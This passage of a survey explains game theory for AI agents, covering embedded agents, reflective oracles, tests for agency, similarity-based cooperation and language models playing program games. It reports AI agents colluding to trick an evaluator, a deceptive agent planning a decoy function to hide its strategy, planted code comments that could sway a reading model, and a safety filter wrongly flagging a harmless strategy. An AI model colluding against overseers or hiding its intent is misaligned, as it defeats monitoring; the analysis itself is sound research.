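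This does not guarantee cooperation. A copy has far more weight than any one stranger of the same complexity, but there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strangers and their weights add up. "Always defect" is also among the simplest policies, and the weight on such policies could keep the two agents defecting forever. Whether *α* is large enough may therefore depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

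### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that the embedded agent mistakes evidence of a good outcome for a cause of it. Cooperating may be evidence that the copy will cooperate, but it lowers the agent's payoff by one point whatever the copy does.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is right for an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world it predicts. If the agent treats its choice as an outside intervention, it ignores the evidence that choice gives about similar agents, which can make its predictions worse and lead to mutual defection.

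The reply leaves the main disagreement open. A causal reasoner can accept that its copy will probably do the same, correctly predict that both will defect, and still choose by comparing the effects of its own two options. Both sides agree that two evidential reasoners get 2 each and two causal reasoners get 1 each, but they disagree about whether this gives either player a reason to cooperate.

*Functional decision theory* also recommends cooperating with a copy. Under this theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere that procedure runs. For a deterministic procedure, this means reasoning about something logically impossible, and nobody has yet defined precisely how to do that. The embedded agent avoids this difficulty because it is uncertain which policy it has, so each option is still possible as far as it knows.

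### Embedded equilibria

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own model, taking into account what the agent's actions reveal. Each model correctly predicts what happens, but the models may make different predictions about actions that no agent takes.

Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma meets this definition. Suppose each agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε. An agent that defected would expect the other to defect too, even as ε shrinks to 0, so each agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both cooperate, as their models predict. Since neither ever defects, neither tests its belief that the other would defect too.

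An *embedded equilibrium* requires the agents to agree on how to fill such gaps. They know each other's policies and share a probability distribution over how those policies might be connected. For example, they might know that a designer gave them both the same program. When an agent considers an action it never takes, it uses this distribution to work out what the others would do. If the distribution instead holds the others' policies fixed, the definition reduces to that of a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium when the shared distribution treats the players as copies, although it is never a Nash equilibrium.

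Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in an infinitely repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The agents must observe every action, know their own payoffs and compute exact best responses. Each must also assign nonzero probability to every possible history and satisfy the grain-of-truth condition explained below. If they all have the same model, their play also approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. In the example of the two identical agents, the equilibrium depended on *α*.

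The result is much weaker when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their own rewards. They converge to a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for private information, but this rules out very little, because any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might cooperate with a defector forever, getting 0 each round, because it believes that defecting would get it no more. Since it never defects, it never learns that defecting would get it 1. An embedded agent may be especially prone to such traps, because it can take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Random exploration could correct the mistake, but it could also do irreparable damage.

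### The grain of truth

The convergence theorem builds on a 1993 result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They proved that decoupled Bayesian players in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the others' actual behavior. Bayesian updating then makes their predictions accurate, even if the other players are still learning.

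John Nachbar and others found that this condition is very hard to satisfy when players consider a large set of possible policies. For example, suppose two patient players each think that the other will always cooperate, always defect or play tit for tat. The best plan is to test the opponent. A player can defect once to see whether the other retaliates, then exploit an unconditional cooperator or resume cooperating with a tit-for-tat player. But this plan isn't one of the three policies, so each player faces a policy they had ruled out.

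They could add the testing policy to their lists, but this changes their beliefs and so may change their best responses, and the new best responses may not be on the lists either. They need a set of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2000, plans optimally using a simplicity prior over all environments that a program could generate. No program can carry out this planning exactly, so the prior excludes any environment that contains another AIXI agent.

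### Reflective oracles

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Agents with an oracle that only predicts ordinary programs still can't predict one another, because they aren't ordinary programs themselves. A *reflective oracle* solves this by answering questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below *p*, but may answer at random if it is exactly *p*.

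This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

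Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Jan Leike and colleagues then used them to give decoupled agents a grain of truth. An agent with access to the oracle can calculate its best response to a mixture of oracle machines. The agent is itself an oracle machine, so it belongs to the set that other agents consider. Meulemans and colleagues extended this method to embedded agents.

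They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of a mixture of machines that can themselves consult it. This oracle gives no weight to computations that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their probability to either output arbitrarily. However, all agents must share the same prior and can ask only a limited number of questions before each action, so they can plan only approximately.

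### What no computer can run

The agents in the theory are *incomputable*, so no computer could run them exactly. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce a sequence of guesses that approaches the right answer, but there is no general way to know when a guess is close enough to use.

A practical system would have to approximate both the oracle and the Bayesian updating, which is usually intractable too. Meulemans and colleagues expect such a system would probably lose its grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the theory's benefit would remain. The prediction-based agents that Weis and colleagues trained to play the Prisoner's Dilemma are an approximation of this kind, so the convergence theorem doesn't explain why they cooperated.

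The theory also requires all agents to consult the same oracle. Its answers are consistent with how every agent will use them, so the agents don't have to make their predictions of one another consistent themselves. Independently built agents would have no shared oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how such agents could predict one another consistently.

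## Detecting other agents and judging how alike they are

An agent that responds to policies must first work out which things around it have policies. A driver in Chicken might be facing another driver, a car with jammed steering or a rock in the road. In most of the models so far, the theorist has already specified the players.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a causal test, by which a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. An investigator applies the test by changing what the system's actions do, letting the system find out, and seeing whether its policy changes. The first two examples below come from the paper, and the third applies the test to Chicken.

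| | Rule before | Change | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock in a pipe** | Block the water | A wider pipe, so water flows past | The same |
| **Thermostat** | Switch on when the room is cold | A cooler in place of the heater | The same |
| **Driver in Chicken** | Swerve if the other driver goes straight | Padded cars, so a crash gives each driver 1.5 | Go straight |

A thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rule for doing so stays the same even when following it makes a cold room colder. Before the padding was added, the driver got 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing, but a driver who knows about the padding now prefers to crash.

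A rule might also change for reasons unrelated to its results, so Kenton and colleagues add a check. If the steering wheel were disconnected, the padding would give the driver no reason to turn it either way. If the driver's rule still changed with the padding, that change would not be a decision about crashing.

A similar check shows what an agent wants. In another of their examples, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it aims for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and aiming left with probability 0.3. If the mouse slipped three times in four, it should aim left. If its position made no difference to its chance of getting cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position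 only as a way to get cheese.

The thermostat and its designers together pass the test, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once its weights are frozen. FairBot isn't an agent by this standard either, because its rule doesn't refer to payoffs and would stay the same if they changed. Its programmer is the agent, but an opponent still has to read FairBot's rule. Something can therefore have a policy worth responding to without being an agent on its own.

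*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition and calls the property "functional agency", because it concerns what a system can do, not whether it has experiences.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents if every agent always plays a best response, experimenters can alter every relevant part of the system, and the agents learn of each change. Under weaker conditions it may find agents that aren't there. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the description of the system is. For example, a common learning system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts their rewards contains two agents in a detailed description but one in a coarser description. The procedure also requires experiments, which a driver who meets a stranger once cannot run.

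### Judging from behaviour alone

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test that only requires watching. The observer compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. Let *L*_A be the average probability that the observer's agent models give to the observed actions, and *L*_D the same for the device models. If the observer starts with no preference, the probability that the system is an agent is

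*L*_A / (*L*_A + *L*_D).

Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. By contrast, for a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than the enormous list of numbers that makes up its network. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing its goal is about as simple as describing its mechanism.

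Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. The device models predicted each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The agent models assumed the triangle was heading for a balloon. The odds were over 100 million to one in favor of a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and over 900 to one in favor of an agent when it went straight to a balloon.

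In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test classed it as an agent if the agent models allowed for a change of goal; otherwise, the device models explained its path better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer and call their definition relative.

Kenton and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. If a system makes only one choice between two actions, "it swerves" is already as short as any explanation in terms of goals. And a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly may look as if it is trying to block the water, because the test is based only on what the system actually does. The causal test correctly shows that the rock is not an agent, but only if someone can change the pipe.

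### Individuals, types and degrees

Once an agent has found another, it may need to identify it as an individual or as a type. A player using tit for tat must recognise individual opponents, or it might punish the wrong one. J. V. Howard's MIRROR recognised a type, the programs with exactly its own text. An agent can also judge similarity by degree, so that a small difference reduces cooperation a little instead of ending it.

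In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied players whose policies depend only on a number that measures how different the players are. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might be able to see that they come from the same code base.

In their main example, each player submits a threshold, *θ*₁ or *θ*₂. Player *i* cooperates if

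|*θ*₁ − *θ*₂| + *Z*ᵢ ≤ *θ*ᵢ,

where *Z*ᵢ is random noise, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and drawn separately for each player. Suppose the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4. The difference is 1/4, so player 1 cooperates if the noise is at most 1/4, and player 2 if it is at most 1/2. They therefore cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. With the standard payoffs, player 1 gets 1.75 on average and player 2 gets 1. Player 2 would do better to copy player 1's threshold, since both would then cooperate half the time and get 1.5.

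If both thresholds are 1, the difference is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and get 2. Now let player 1 lower its threshold by *d*, where *d* is at most 1/2. Player 1's own probability of cooperating falls to 1 − 2*d*, because its threshold has dropped and the measured difference has risen. Player 2's falls to 1 − *d*. Player 1's payoff is then

1 + 2(1 − *d*) − (1 − 2*d*) = 2.

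Player 1 gains nothing, and it loses if it lowers the threshold further or raises it, so two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium, but only just. With the paper's own payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for lone defection, player 1 would lose exactly *d* points by lowering the threshold by *d*.

Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection. Making the noise ten times larger makes no important difference, because the players can make their thresholds ten times larger too. The shape of the noise matters more than its size. If the noise follows a bell curve and the payoffs are standard, the equilibria are shared thresholds no higher than the peak of the curve, so each player cooperates at most half the time and gets at most 1.5.

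With a suitable measure of how different two policies are, equilibria based on similarity can produce any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax value, including very unequal ones. But that measure can be artificial, such as one that is 0 for a particular pair of policies and 1 for any other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with more natural measures, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. The measure must be symmetric between the players, rate copies as most similar and give little information when policies are very different. Roughly, the payoffs are equal because a player who was getting less could do better by copying the other's policy.

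### Learning to cooperate with similar agents

Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a harder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating meant reproducing one complicated mathematical function and defecting meant reproducing another. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave −5. The networks took turns adjusting towards a best response to each other.

None of the 26 runs from random starting points led to cooperation. A network benefits from cooperating with similar policies only if its opponent does so too, and a random network doesn't. In 28 other runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks. It learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to defect when it was large. When two of these networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average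 payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the practice stage, but partly unlearned this while training against each other.

### Language models and their copies

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes conflicting evidence on whether language models can tell when they are dealing with a copy. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models. Also in 2024, Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers from a set and found no consistent ability to do so. The models seemed to choose whichever answer was best.

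Long and Teplica tested how models play when told they are facing themselves. Two models played 20 rounds of a *public goods game*. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60 percent and the players split it equally, so a player who contributed a point lost 0.2 points overall and the other player gained 0.8. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the same model.

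The false description changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 generally gave less to a supposed copy when told to put collective welfare first, and more when told to put their own payoff first. Llama 4 did not show this pattern.

These effects shrank when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing and no longer asked for their reasoning. No average difference exceeded 1.3 points, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly gave less to supposed copies. In a third experiment, four real copies played together. With the collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more when it was told they were copies, the reverse of the first result. The opponent's name affects how much these models give, but the effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Because the prompt supplied the name, the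 experiments don't show that a model would recognise a copy unaided.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine newer and older models a similarity score before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of trials at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. Each of these rates comes from only ten trials.

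Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turned this into a *similarity equilibrium*, in which a player who considers deviating expects the other to deviate in the same way with probability *b*. With the standard payoffs, a player who defects from mutual cooperation expects

3(1 − *b*) + *b* = 3 − 2*b*,

which is less than 2 if *b* is above 1/2. Above that point, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because switching to cooperation gives 2*b*, which is more than 1. An embedded agent needed the same probability of 1/2 that its opponent was a copy. When *b* is 0, the definition reduces to that of a Nash equilibrium. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally instead, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker.

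A score should matter only if it helps predict how the other player will act in this game. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test the score came from, but which test it was made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25 percent of trials and Gemma in about 67 percent.

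The models also rated themselves as more similar than their answers suggested. On a set of very hard academic questions, different models often gave different answers. When Kundu and colleagues based the similarity score on how often the answers agreed, the models almost always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, their average payoff was 1.62. The higher similarity scores helped the models here, but Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate them.

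### Beliefs about the other program

A similarity score compresses everything an agent knows about its opponent into one number. Duclaux and colleagues developed a more general model of partial transparency, in which each program receives a belief, meaning a probability for every program the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map* *τ* determines which belief each opponent produces. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, their actions are

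*a*₁ = *p*₁(*τ*₁(*p*₂)) and *a*₂ = *p*₂(*τ*₂(*p*₁)).

If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted, this is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, neither program can respond to the other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

Between these extremes, information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose each program can see which company wrote its opponent, and every company offers both cooperators and defectors. If the opponent cooperates with a player's program, that player could switch to a defector from the same company without the opponent noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such undetectable changes, the equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game. Testing a program beforehand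 has the same weakness if the program can distinguish a test from the real game.

Their programs handle uncertainty with a level of caution, *α*. The cautious version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is at least *α*. For example, if it gives probability 0.6 to such opponents and 0.4 to DefectBot, it cooperates when *α* is 0.5 and defects when *α* is 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can mistakenly cooperate with a defector.

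Duclaux and colleagues ran this model on the eight programs from their population simulations, with the same payoffs. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. One kind of signal compared how programs behave, and the other compared their source code. This table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

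| Caution *α* | Signal about behaviour | Signal about code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

With *α* at 0.8 and a signal about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

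Mutual defection remained an equilibrium even at full transparency. In another equilibrium, both players cooperated 11 times in 18. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chose it with probability at least 1/9. These results assume that proofs of failed searches exceed the limit on proof length. When such proofs did fit within the limit, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold for it.

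### When cooperation is collusion

In Tucker's story, the two suspects cooperate by staying silent, which is good for them and bad for the district attorney. Duclaux and colleagues consider the same situation among AI systems. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work or argue against it in a debate. If each system is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither does, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation defeats the purpose of the method.

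Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face as an example of surprising cooperation. The agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and may all fail in the same way at once, for instance in financial markets.

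Duclaux and colleagues therefore think designers should control transparency. They expect more transparency to increase collusion among advanced language models too, but they tested only small programs. Withholding information might be less effective with language models. In the theory, a signal that reveals nothing about behaviour cannot support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but two of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated based on coin tosses.

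## Language models that read each other's programs

An agent's full policy would reveal much more about how it will act than a similarity score or a company name does, but most learning agents store their policies in a form that other agents can't use. Program games avoid this problem because the players submit readable code. Language models can both write and interpret programs, so researchers have tested since 2025 how well they can play such games.

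### Why neural policies are hard to read

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why one neural network cannot simply take another as input. The first is that a network can have billions of weights, and if two networks each took the other's weights as input, each would have to grow whenever the other did.

The second is that very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two of a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may also behave alike even though their weights look unrelated.

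Source code is shorter and more structured, but programs were not good at analysing that either. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. A 2014 successor gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Language models can interpret code they have never seen. Lin and colleagues therefore write policies as Python programs and use a language model to work out how to respond to them.

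### Writing a best response to a program

In their method, the language model takes one agent's source code and returns source code for the other agent, which should be a best response. The method has six steps:

1. Each agent starts with a simple program.
2. One agent's program stays fixed. The model reads it and writes a program for the other agent.
3. The new program runs in an isolated environment. If it crashes or fails a test, the model receives the error message.
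4. The two programs play several games, and the model receives a record of every state, action and reward.
5. A tool called TextGrad uses this feedback to revise the model's instructions, and the model tries again. This repeats a set number of times.
6. The agents swap roles. After a set number of swaps, the method returns the pair of programs that earned the highest total reward.

Lin and colleagues tested the method with OpenAI's o4-mini on games where the players have the same interests. In one, the climbing game, both players receive the number in the payoff table cell that their actions select.

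| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Row and Column both do best if they both play A. But against a partner who chooses at random, A earns Row about −6.3 on average and C earns about 3.7, so a cautious learner may never discover the best outcome. If Row can read Column's program and see that it always plays A, the risk disappears. The agents quickly reached the best total of 22 in this game, and also found the best outcome in two other coordination games.

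They did worse on a 5 × 5 grid where both had to collect each piece of food together. Some games came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average varied widely and fell in later steps. Some of the programs did not run.

Lin and colleagues report no baselines, such as the same model without access to the other agent's code, so the results don't show how much that access helped. The finished programs don't read their opponents' code. In the climbing game, each simply plays A. One contains the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." The comment has no effect when the program runs, but it could influence a language model that reads it.

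The method would not produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best response to a program that doesn't read its opponent is to defect. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a related method in which a model writes a best response to a mixture of opposing programs. The model's prompt can contain the opposing programs' code, a summary written by a language model, or both.

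### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Lin and colleagues credit them as the first to use language models to interpret code in program games.

They first measured how well models read code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model must predict whether a program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

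The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time with the original code and 84.2 percent of the time after Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and replaced the names with meaningless strings. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40.2 to 79.7 percent when it reasoned step by step. The models made more mistakes on programs that choose randomly. Newer models would probably do better.

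Is this accurate enough to support cooperation? Suppose a player reads its opponent's program correctly with probability *r*, then cooperates if it expects cooperation and defects otherwise. With the standard payoffs, the opponent's average payoffs are

cooperating: 2*r*

defecting: 3(1 − *r*) + *r* = 3 − 2*r*.

Cooperating is better if *r* is above 3/4. When *r* is 0.88, cooperating yields 1.76 and defecting yields 1.24. But nobody wrote the SPARC programs to fool a language model. If an author could write a defector that the reader mistook for a cooperator more than 38 percent of the time, defecting would yield more than 1.76. SPARC also doesn't test the circular case, in which each program's action depends on its reading of the other.

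### Ten matches between programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had agents based on the open model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches. Each match was either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or a coin game like the one used to test LOLA. Before each match, an agent saw the earlier results and its opponent's previous program. It described a strategy in words, then turned it into Python. The program received its opponent's current code but could analyse it only by ordinary means, such as keyword searches.

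The agents had three kinds of instructions, and another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs they wrote.

| Instructions | Typical programs |
|---|---|
| **Maximise your score cooperatively, without deception** | Mostly defences against the opponent's last program, and some imitation of it |
| **Maximise your score, with deception where useful** | The most attempts at exploitation, and almost all the feints |
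| **Maximise your score** | A mixture of defence and exploitation |

All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, even though their instructions encouraged deception.

The programs analysed their opponents' current code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. The agents still adapted, since only 9.9 percent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But they mostly adapted between matches and responded to past moves within them, which is closer to repeated play than to a one-shot program game.

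Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. The plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could prevail in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these results approximate program equilibria, but a program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better, and the simulation compares only three sets of instructions.

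One deceptive agent noticed that its opponent in the coin game always followed a simple rule for chasing coins. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and to hide this from readers of its program with a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program predicted the opponent's move but contained neither the decoy nor the comment.

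In a separate experiment, pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, they cooperated on 85.5 percent of moves. After both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. Cooperating with similar programs avoids the fragility of exact text matching, but the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which could produce the same result without comparing code. They also suggested counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, which an opponent could exploit by adding text that has no effect.

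### Strategies written in prose

A program that only passes its opponent's code to a language model and acts on the answer contributes little to the decision. Glass therefore had players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each game, one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model reads both strategies and decides which option the dictator's strategy requires.

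Glass assumes that extra units matter less to a player who already has many. When the dictator shares, it loses about 0.68 in utility and the other player gains about 3.43. A player therefore loses about five times as much utility when it misses a share because others misread its strategy as when it shares once by mistake.

Nine strategies played one another and themselves in both roles. Mirror, which shares exactly when the other player would share with it, came first. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last.

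When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their strategies, and unlike two FairBots, they have no proof that determines which they choose. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ran the tournament, chose sharing, partly by analogy with tit for tat. Glass argues that Mirror's author probably intended this, but the outcome depends on the model as well as the strategy.

Two other models reached the same decision as Opus in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings. They disagreed with Opus on harder judgements, such as whether a strategy was too generous to defectors. A substitute made eight of the decisions for one of these models, Claude Fable 5, because its safety filters wrongly flagged a harmless strategy as a cybersecurity risk.

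Accurate reading can also lead to conflict. One strategy, Cooperation Coalition, punishes players who share with everyone, because their generosity rewards defectors. Another, Chivalry, punishes anyone who would take from those players. Both are meant to reward cooperation, but each breaks the other's rules, so when they read each other correctly, they take from each other.

### Checking a model's conclusions

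DupocBot acts on a proof, but a language model's prediction guarantees nothing, so an agent that acts on it can cooperate with a defector.

A model could instead search for a proof and have Lean check it. If Lean rejected the proof, the agent could defect. Duclaux and colleagues expect that more realistic games will need more automated proof search. Finding a proof would be much harder if the opponent's program asked a language model what to do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models could meet that standard.

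### Making sure the disclosed code runs

In these experiments, the researchers ran the programs that the agents submitted. But outside a laboratory, a company could publish a cooperative program and run a different one.

*Trusted execution* addresses this by running a program in isolation on a protected part of a computer chip. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, which others can compare with the published code. They must still trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. They also need to know that the program controls the owner's real action, since the owner could run it and ignore the result. If the policy is a neural network, the signed statement can confirm which weights are running, but it doesn't make them easier to understand.

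Players could also rely on a third party. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with six language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. In one version, the models could let a mediator with a published plan act for them. A mediator can fill the role of the flexible lawyers in the divorce example by cooperating only if both players delegate, so neither player has to read the other's code.

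In another version, the models could agree to a contract that required payments for certain actions. For example, if a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In both versions, the models proposed the mediators or contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The models averaged 0.07 without any such arrangement, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, the average reached about 1 with either arrangement. However, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract.

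The experiment also enforced the mediator's plan and the payments automatically. In practice, a mediator must control the players' actions, and whoever enforces a contract must find out who defected and collect the money. Software can enforce a contract by holding deposits, but it needs reliable information about what happened and can take no more than the deposit. Lin and colleagues add that decentralised cryptographic systems can support commitments but bring new security risks.

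### What economists expect to change

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents able to condition their actions on each other's source code could commit and coordinate in ways that people cannot. They also expect agents to handle memory and preferences differently from people. An agent might avoid storing information because not knowing it gives a strategic advantage, or change its own preferences so that its future self better serves its present goals. Disclosing such an agent's code once would not be enough to predict its behavior, because the same code could act differently with different memory or preferences.

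Owners could also choose their agents' preferences to gain an advantage in bargaining. Schelling observed that delegating bargaining to someone with different incentives can help, and Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent's preferences may be much easier to choose than a person's. In Chicken, an owner could build an agent that values a crash at 1.5 instead of 0, which makes going straight the agent's dominant choice. If the other driver can verify this from the code, they swerve and the owner gets 3. But if both owners do this, the agents crash and both owners get 0. Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom to choose preferences could start a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from bargaining.

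An owner may not even be able to disclose an agent's preferences accurately. Hadfield and Koh point out that, because of how developers train agents, nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising.
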